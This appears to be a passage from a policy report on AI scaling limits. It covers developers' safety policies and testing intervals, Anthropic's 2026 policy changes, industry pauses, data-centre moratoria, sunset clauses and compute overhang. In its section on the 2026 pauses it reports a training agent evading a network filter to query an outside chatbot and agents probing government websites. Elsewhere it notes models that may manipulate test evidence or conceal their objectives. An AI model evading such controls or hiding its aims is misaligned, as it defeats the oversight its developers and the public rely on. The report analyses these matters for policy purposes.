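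Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without help. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not provide the safeguards that a model's level required.

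Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, to find out when it was approaching the next level. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the rule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, was a little looser. The company was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

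Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective compute has risen by a factor of $K$ if a newly pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with $K$ times the training compute. Only Anthropic has the data needed to calculate this, and it called the best method an open research question. It had no way to measure gains from later training, so it used elapsed time for those.

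These triggers tied obligations to growth but did not cap anything by themselves. Version 2.2 did allow one direct limit. If a model tested just below a dangerous level, the executive in charge of the policy could keep further training below the next fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

### Why testing falls behind

If training compute grows by a factor of $c$ each year and methods improve by a factor of $a$, effective compute grows by $c \times a$. The number of months between tests, for a trigger at a $k$-fold increase, is

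$$T = \frac{12 \ln k}{\ln(c \times a)}$$

With $c = 5$, the intervals are as follows:

| Efficiency gain per year ($a$) | Growth of effective compute per year | Months between tests, fourfold trigger | Months between tests, sixfold trigger | Share of the fourfold interval that a month of testing takes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 6.1 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 6x | 30x | 4.9 | 6.3 | 20% |
| 10x | 50x | 4.3 | 5.5 | 24% |
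| 60x | 300x | 2.9 | 3.8 | 34% |

If AI progress doubled in speed, the intervals between tests would halve. Anthropic's current policy defines such a doubling as making two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. Growth of 15x a year would then become $15^2 = 225$x, and a test required after every fourfold increase would be due every 3.1 months.

The work of testing does not shrink in the same way. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to work out how someone might misuse the model, run the tests, try hard to draw out hidden abilities, and forecast how much the model would improve by the next round. It hoped to finish this work and decide what to do within about a month. Some evidence takes much longer to gather. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial on whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. AI can speed up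 some of the testing, but Anthropic warns that a sufficiently capable model might manipulate the evidence.

Within a year, Anthropic had trouble meeting the three-month interval. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it extended the time limit to six months, arguing that the old one led to rushed, lower-quality tests, but it kept the fourfold trigger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the new version weaker because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due.

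Both companies also tried to leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind wanted its warning tests to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a dangerous level. With tests at every sixfold increase, this leaves no slack, since a model that narrowly avoids the warning at one test could reach the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic originally combined a sixfold margin with tests at every fourfold increase, which leaves a factor of 1.5. A developer growing at 15x a year uses up that factor in 1.8 months, which is long enough to finish a month of testing but hardly enough to build missing safeguards. At 225x a year, it takes 0.9 months.

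Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict how far any model was from a threshold. It then replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement to estimate future progress.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause training if a model became capable enough to need level 3 security before that security was ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

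Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this kind of argument. It must then match their safety measures before continuing. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

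A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. This is close to a doubling, so the company may soon have to decide whether the clauses on delay apply.

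The current policy also has no fourfold trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, however fast it is growing. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. This timetable avoids rushed tests but allows more growth between them when progress is fast. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it rises nearly fourfold in six months, and if it grows 225x a year, it rises fifteenfold.

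*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which require an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level.

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds were much vaguer in practice than the company had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high either.
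- Governments had done little, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. A report from the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The policy itself also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly says that some safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

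Anthropic had rejected part of this reasoning in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own models, citing the danger of a race to the bottom.

The company's weakest reason is that the thresholds are vague. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have paused as a precaution too. The argument about impossible safeguards is better, because a company that kept the pledge might have to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued. But Anthropic made the pledge specifically for cases where a safeguard was missing.

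Critics had accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments before the 2026 change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards without publishing the warning tests for level 4, although it had promised in 2023 to publish them first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic explained the 2026 change openly, which answers the complaint about scrutiny, but the change still removed the promise. Häggström's objection to the 14-day waiting period also applies to the new policy, since he argued that a company in Anthropic's position should slow down whatever its rivals do.

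The earlier versions did have some effect. Anthropic says they led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

Outside scrutiny under the new policy is limited. Anthropic's chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on comparisons with rivals. At least one independent reviewer must see the full report, but only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. California may also be unable to enforce the policy's promises as part of a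 "frontier AI framework", because Anthropic meets the requirements of SB 53 through a separate document.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped some training twice after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

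The second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said it had used the time for safety and security work.

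Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and so moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

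| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack | Agents that evaded controls or probed outside systems | Higher standards that the company set for itself |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for deployment, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model, and some releases |
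| What the pause did not cover | Other kinds of training | Less capable models, and safety work | Smaller research projects, and safety work |
| Length | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Until OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards | At least six weeks |
| Who decides when it ends | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Anthropic used the delay to improve its security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the extra time was useful and that the systems had badly needed attention. Amodei said AI-driven searches for flaws were typically finding similar numbers across the industry.

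The delay's effect on Anthropic's progress is less clear. If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks. The company also kept researching and selling, and it announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its next model could therefore benefit from better methods when training begins, so the loss of capability is probably smaller than six weeks' normal progress. Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

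Outsiders could check little of this. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm that a large training run has not started. But only the company will judge in January whether its safety and security are good enough, and it has said it will extend the delay if they are not. OpenAI complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

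Under the common standard OpenAI proposed in November, a developer would in effect need a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run likely to take the system past a capability threshold. Anthropic also recommends that developers make such arguments to outside bodies with the authority to reject them. Neither company has agreed to let an outside body veto its own training.

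### How far voluntary limits can go

The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can quickly stop a large part of its work without a law requiring it, even at some disadvantage to itself. They are also evidence against the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible. But the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two.

The companies also chose these pauses case by case. The fourfold trigger did not prompt any of them, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its strongest promise to pause. Its policy did not require the six-week delay, although in April the company had added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This freedom lets a company respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But rivals, investors and the public can't predict when the company will pause, and rivals have less reason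 to match restraint that may end at any time.

Anthropic repeatedly loosened its fixed rules as they became harder to follow. Each change had a defensible reason, and early rules about a new technology were bound to need correction. Still, a commitment that a company can rewrite is weakest when it is hardest to keep. Under the Fed's order against Wells Fargo, by contrast, the bank could not decide for itself that its controls were good enough.

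A law could revive the old trigger and require developers to stop training more capable models until outside testers had finished. If each round of tests takes $m$ months, effective compute can then grow by at most

$$G = 4^{12/(T+m)}$$

a year, where $T$ is the time the developer would otherwise take to grow fourfold. At an underlying pace of 15x a year, a month of testing reduces growth to about 10x, and three months reduce it to about 6x. If the underlying pace rose to 225x, a month of testing would reduce it to about 60x. The delay takes up a seventh of each cycle at the slower pace and a quarter at the faster one, so the rule would automatically slow rapid progress more.

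The real effect would be smaller, because a developer could keep buying chips and looking for better methods while it waited. The testers would also gain considerable influence over the speed of AI development, since every week they took would delay the next model. They would need enough staff to finish on time and fixed standards for passing.

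## Temporary bans and sunset clauses

A company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time, but lawmakers who impose a pause have to decide how it ends. They can set an end date, name a condition, or schedule a review after which the rule expires unless they renew it. The choice matters most when nobody acts, because a rule with an end date lapses while a ban that lasts until a condition is met stays in force. The cap on Wells Fargo, for example, remained until the Fed accepted the bank's fixes.

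Some temporary AI bans have little to do with frontier AI. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). The temporary measures most likely to affect frontier developers concern data centres and the testing of large models.

| Measure | What it covers | How it ends | Status |
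|---|---|---|---|
| Federal data-centre moratorium | AI data centres of any size, and some others above 20 megawatts | When Congress has passed certain laws and expressly ends the ban | Proposed |
| Maine's L.D. 307 | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more | On 1 November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| New York governor's order | Data centres of 50 megawatts or more | When the state finishes a study | In force since July 2026 |
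| New York legislature's act | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more | After one year | Awaiting the governor's decision in late November 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | After seven years, unless Congress renews the programme | Proposed |

### Bans on new data centres

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, as AI hardware often requires. The bill contains no exemptions, even for projects already under construction.

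The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls the moratorium a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity, but the conditions for ending it go far beyond safety. Congress would first have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and make companies share the wealth it creates. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment, receive subsidies or go ahead without local consent, and they would have to create union jobs. One of the new laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

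In practice, the bill's moratorium is a permanent ban that a later Congress may repeal. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a majority that disliked the ban could lift it without meeting any of the conditions. If Congress were deadlocked, the ban would continue even if everyone agreed that the original danger had passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors for the House version, which followed in June.

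Maine's legislature instead chose a fixed date for its ban to end. The bill would have stopped state agencies and towns from issuing permits for the data centres it covered. Its definition, described in Mondaq's *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*, was broad enough to include data centres unrelated to AI. A 13-member council would have reported nine months before the ban expired, giving legislators time to replace it with permanent rules.

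Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill with that exemption (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Legislators had soundly defeated an amendment to exempt it, and on 29 April they fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, according to IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026).

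New York then became the first state to impose a statewide ban. Hochul's order of 14 July stops the state from issuing certain environmental permits. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. The ban ends when a state department completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, whatever the study finds. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so a governor could probably extend the ban by letting the study run late.

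The New York legislature had passed a stricter ban on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act also requires an environmental report, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported on 23 November that Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the act.

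Texas reportedly paused some grid approvals in August 2026 until an audit was complete, so that pause would also end on a condition. The town of East Fishkill, New York, adopted a three-year ban in June, blocking a proposed one-gigawatt data centre, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026).

### A federal testing programme with an expiry date

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included a true sunset clause in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced models for dangers such as deception and loss of control. Developers could not release a model unless they took part and handed over whatever the department asked for, including the model's weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

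Section 5(d) would end the programme seven years after the bill becomes law, "unless renewed by Congress". The duty to take part has no expiry date, but it would have no effect without the programme. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. Congress would therefore have several years of test results before it voted on renewal. The bill was still before the U.S. Senate in February 2026.

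If training compute grew 5x a year, the largest training run would be about 78,000 times larger when the programme came up for renewal after seven years. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced model before then, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

### Arguments over end dates

An end date makes sense when nobody knows how long a restriction will be needed. Median forecasts for fully automated coding, for example, differ by three years among members of the AI Futures Project. If automated research never accelerates much, a temporary rule expires without Congress having to repeal it. A deadline also gives officials a reason to decide what comes next. WAMC reports that Hochul is already preparing rules to follow her ban and has suggested that companies pay host communities $1 million per megawatt.

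Supporters also expect temporary rules to pass more easily. Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May and imposed a pause two months later, which fits that view. But the shift in public opinion also gave her a reason to change her mind during an election campaign. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her pause to the legislature's act. Both would last about a year, so the group's preference probably has more to do with the pause's higher size limit than with its being temporary.

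A known end date gives companies useful certainty and also encourages them to wait out the rule. Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the Maine bill, told IT Brew that it would have given data-centre developers "regulatory certainty". But a developer that expects a limit on training to expire in two years can time its chip purchases for that day, and has little reason to redesign its research to comply in the meantime.

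A sunset clause could end a popular rule unintentionally if legislators deadlock over renewing it. In September 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for a mild bill on who pays for the power infrastructure that data centres need. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, the Senate blocked the bill even though 57 senators voted to proceed, because most Democrats wanted a mandatory rule. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* that the Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a broader bill with a stronger provision, clearing the 60-vote threshold. Senators had resolved their disagreement within weeks, at least for a procedural vote, but a restriction due to expire in October would already have lapsed.

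Each renewal also gives companies another chance to lobby. New York legislators voted almost unanimously to make AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul vetoed it in November, WXXI News reports. She gave constitutional reasons, so the lobbying may not have been decisive. But voters are unlikely to put much opposing pressure on politicians at renewal time. Although 63% of New York voters in a September poll did not want a data centre in their area after the ban ended, only 2% of likely voters in October named AI data centres as the most important issue in the governor's race.

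### What happened to earlier temporary laws

Research on temporary laws is mostly legal argument and case histories, and little of it measures whether such laws lead to better rules. Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), argued that they suit newly recognised risks because a legislature can act on limited information, learn from the results and decide again. But supporters who want to keep such a law have to get it passed again. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also favours temporary laws for fast-changing technologies, provided that someone properly evaluates the law before it ends.

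The American ban on assault weapons shows how a restriction can lapse despite majority support. Congress enacted it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004, senators voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, then rejected the bill itself. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired that September, although President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension.

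Ten years was also too short to judge the ban. It exempted weapons and large magazines made before it took effect, so a huge legal stock remained. For that reason, Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department concluded that it was too early to assess the ban's effect on gun crime. A training limit that left existing models and chips in use could be just as hard to evaluate by its expiry date.

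The temporary ban in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, by contrast, became permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the question. The commission failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. Congress still extended the ban repeatedly, once retroactively after it had lapsed for more than a year, and removed its end date in 2016.

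The review that the end date was supposed to prompt had little influence on either outcome. Internet companies wanted the tax ban to continue, whereas the gun industry wanted the weapons ban to end. A restriction on AI developers looks more like the weapons ban, because the companies with the most at stake would gain from its expiry. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that lawmakers should not rely on evidence alone to get a restriction renewed.

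### The jump when a freeze ends

A compute overhang grows with the length of the freeze and with the number of chips companies buy during it. Suppose a freeze on training lasts $T$ years and a developer's stock of chips grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If the developer then uses the same share of its chips for the same number of days as before, its first run can be larger by a factor of

$$H = g^T$$

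With $g = 2.5$ and $T = 2$, the run can be 6.25 times as large on the day the freeze ends. If methods had also improved threefold each year, its effective compute would be about 56 times the old level.

Without the freeze, training compute growing 5x a year and the same improvement in methods would have raised effective compute 225-fold over the two years. Growth at that pace covers the gap between 56 and 225 in about six months. The two-year freeze would therefore delay progress by only about six months in the long run, plus the time it takes to train the first large model. In general, the lasting delay is

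$$D = T\left(1 - \frac{\ln(g \times a')}{\ln(c \times a)}\right)$$

years. Here $c$ and $a$ are the yearly growth of training compute and the yearly gain from better methods without a freeze, and $a'$ is the gain from methods during the freeze. The table uses $c = 5$ and $a = 3$.

| Yearly growth of the chip stock during a two-year freeze | Possible jump in run size | Lasting delay if methods keep improving 3x a year | Lasting delay if methods stop improving |
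|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 25x | None | 10 months |
| 2.5x | 6.25x | 6 months | 16 months |
| 1.5x | 2.25x | 11 months | 20 months |
| No growth | None | 14 months | 24 months |

Even if it causes little lasting delay, a two-year freeze would still give safety researchers time to work with models that were not getting much stronger. The danger is that developers would then make up much of the missed progress in a single step, with no intermediate models to test. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) makes a similar argument against any pause.

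There is little evidence for such a jump. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to test the idea, because a stock of chips growing 2.5x a year grows only about 11% in six weeks.

The jump may also be smaller than the formula gives. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, since training, research and internal use take up most of Anthropic's compute, though strong customer demand would partly offset this. Ho's finding of nearly flat training compute suggests that developers don't always make the largest training run their compute allows. And a run six times larger than any before may fail because of engineering problems that smaller steps would have exposed. These arguments make the full 6.25x jump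 less likely, but a regulator could hardly rely on them, because the jump could happen if even one company tried it.

### Ways to soften the jump

A stepped release replaces the freeze with a ceiling that rises on a schedule. If the ceiling rises by a factor of $s$ each year, it catches up with the chip stock after

$$t = \frac{T \ln g}{\ln(s/g)}$$

years, provided that $s$ is larger than $g$. After a two-year freeze with $g = 2.5$, a ceiling that rises 5x a year takes 2.6 years to catch up. One that doubles every three months takes about a year. Regulators could test the models at each step and stop the schedule if something went wrong.

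A stepped release works only if somebody still has the power to enforce it after the freeze. If the freeze ends because Congress failed to renew it, the ceiling disappears along with the ban. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the steps into the original law and scheduling them before the expiry date, so that the restriction loosens in stages over its last year or two.

Limiting the supply of chips prevents the overhang from forming. In the table, a freeze with no growth in chips causes a lasting delay of 14 months instead of six. Bans on new data centres work this way, and their effects would fade gradually after they ended because data centres take time to build. But on their own, these bans still let developers train new models on existing chips. They also leave customers short of computing power.

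The state bans would only loosely limit supply, because their size limits reflect the strain on the grid and have little to do with the danger of a model. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site just below 20 megawatts could hold about 14,000 of them. At the speeds used earlier for the draft treaty, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over a year.

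Companies could also build elsewhere. When Sanders first called for a moratorium in December 2025, Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thought it "extremely likely" that about the same capacity would be built in other places, leaving the United States weaker. Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI replied that anyone who considers AI an existential risk should welcome a delay in building it, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). The bill Sanders introduced in March tries to prevent such a shift by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The ban would slow construction abroad only where developers depend on American chips.

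For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the parties would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed. None could then gain by breaking it and racing ahead with its stockpile. This would deal with the overhang more thoroughly than a schedule, which nobody would be left to enforce after a collapse. But it would also destroy the computing power that hospitals, businesses and safety researchers use, and each party would need to be confident that its rivals had no hidden chips.

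The group considers such a mechanism less important for a rule in the United States alone. A stepped release fits better there, because American companies would have a strong claim to compensation for any chips they had to destroy.

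## What limits would do to the growth companies have promised

Any of these limits would apply to companies that have already announced rapid growth and signed contracts to support it. These companies plan to grow in revenue, compute and capability, and a rule can greatly reduce growth in one of these while barely affecting another.

### What the companies plan

OpenAI's clearest target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its financial targets are known from press reports, because it has not sold shares to the public. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and expected more than $280 billion in revenue that year.

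Anthropic's figures are firmer, since it had to file a prospectus (an S-1) before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, as Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports from the filing. These figures are results rather than targets. Quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

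Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $900.9 billion that run to 2045, according to an amended S-1 cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026 and about half the total by the end of 2030. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on The Information, puts the planned electrical capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Computing power would grow faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

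Anthropic also plans to automate its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter was cited earlier as thezvi's, interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. He says the filing claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei wrote that no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. Both statements can hold only if Anthropic can automate much of its research, keep people in charge of it and still compete with companies that go further.

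The large technology companies are spending on a similar scale. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending. Meta also hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

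### Anthropic's plan under five rules

Suppose that Anthropic keeps to its plan and that one of the following rules takes effect for every American developer in January 2027.

| Rule | Revenue | Compute | Capability and automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP on each training run | Sales of existing models continue, but new ones improve more slowly | Anthropic can keep buying and using chips | The largest runs stop, while methods keep improving |
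| 70/25/5 compute shares | May rise at first, then suffer as models age | Anthropic can keep buying chips | Compute for capability research falls about 13-fold |
| 60-day wait | Barely changes | Does not change | Each generation takes about a week longer now, and up to 60 days longer if AI does nearly all the research |
| Capability threshold | Does not change until a model reaches the threshold | Anthropic must pay for its chips even while the rule blocks its next model | Stops at the threshold until safety catches up |
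| Two-year freeze on training | Depends entirely on ageing models | Capacity and bills keep growing | No new models, though research on methods may continue |

The ceiling of $10^{27}$ operations per run would constrain Anthropic almost immediately. A tenth of its planned five gigawatts could power very roughly 360,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier for the draft treaty, those chips would reach the ceiling in about a month. With a tenth of 15 gigawatts, it would take 11 days. Anthropic could still fill its data centres with customers' work, experiments and many separate runs at the limit, so most of its contracts would remain useful.

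A 60-day wait would barely affect sales, because customers could use a new model from the first day. It would mainly affect the plan to automate research, and only slightly. By Lifland's estimate, it would delay fully automated AI research by two months, which would move a target like OpenAI's from March to about May 2028.

A capability threshold is harder to plan for, since its effect on growth depends on how quickly safety improves. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If that happens, the company might be unable to show that it had met the condition for continuing, even if its models were safe.

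The freeze would be the most expensive of the five. If Anthropic's payments are spread evenly within each period the filing gives, about $200 billion would come due during the two years. Some of that would pay for capacity to serve customers, but the capacity meant for training would have no obvious use. By July 2027 every model on sale would be more than six months old, unless the company had held back models it finished before the freeze. When the freeze ended, Anthropic would have three times as much power available for its first new training run.

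### Selling more of an older model

A share rule could increase revenue from existing models. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so requiring at least 70% would give customers at least 2.6 times as much compute. If prices held and customers bought all of it, as current unmet demand suggests they might, revenue would rise by the same factor. Tom's Hardware estimates that, before research costs, the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

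Prices may fall, however, because customers pay for the newest models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the filing, according to TechCentral.ie. Buyers also pay much more for better models. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different companies' models, models that anyone can download handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending.

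The extra sales would make up for a fall of up to 61% in revenue per unit of compute:

$$1 - \frac{0.27}{0.70} \approx 0.61$$

That is a large cushion, but prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly. The investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing the same amount of text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that pace, prices fall by 61% in about six months.

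This probably exaggerates the danger. Part of the price decline comes from models that need less computing, which let the same chips serve more text. The rule would also hold back American rivals, so none of them could soon offer a much better model. Developers outside the rule still could, although ChinaTalk does not expect all the lost revenue to go to Chinese companies. Anthropic's revenue would therefore probably rise in the first months of a share rule. Whether it stayed higher would depend on how fast developers outside the rule caught up.

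### Contracts and investors

Long-term contracts give a company a strong reason to oppose anything that might reduce its revenue. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it arranges too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it arranges too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth. Such a plan allows for weak demand, but the company might still be unable to pay if a law stopped it from training its next model.

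Most of the contracts are hard to leave. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven deals worth $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. Google and Amazon can collect their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Ending it would save Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month.

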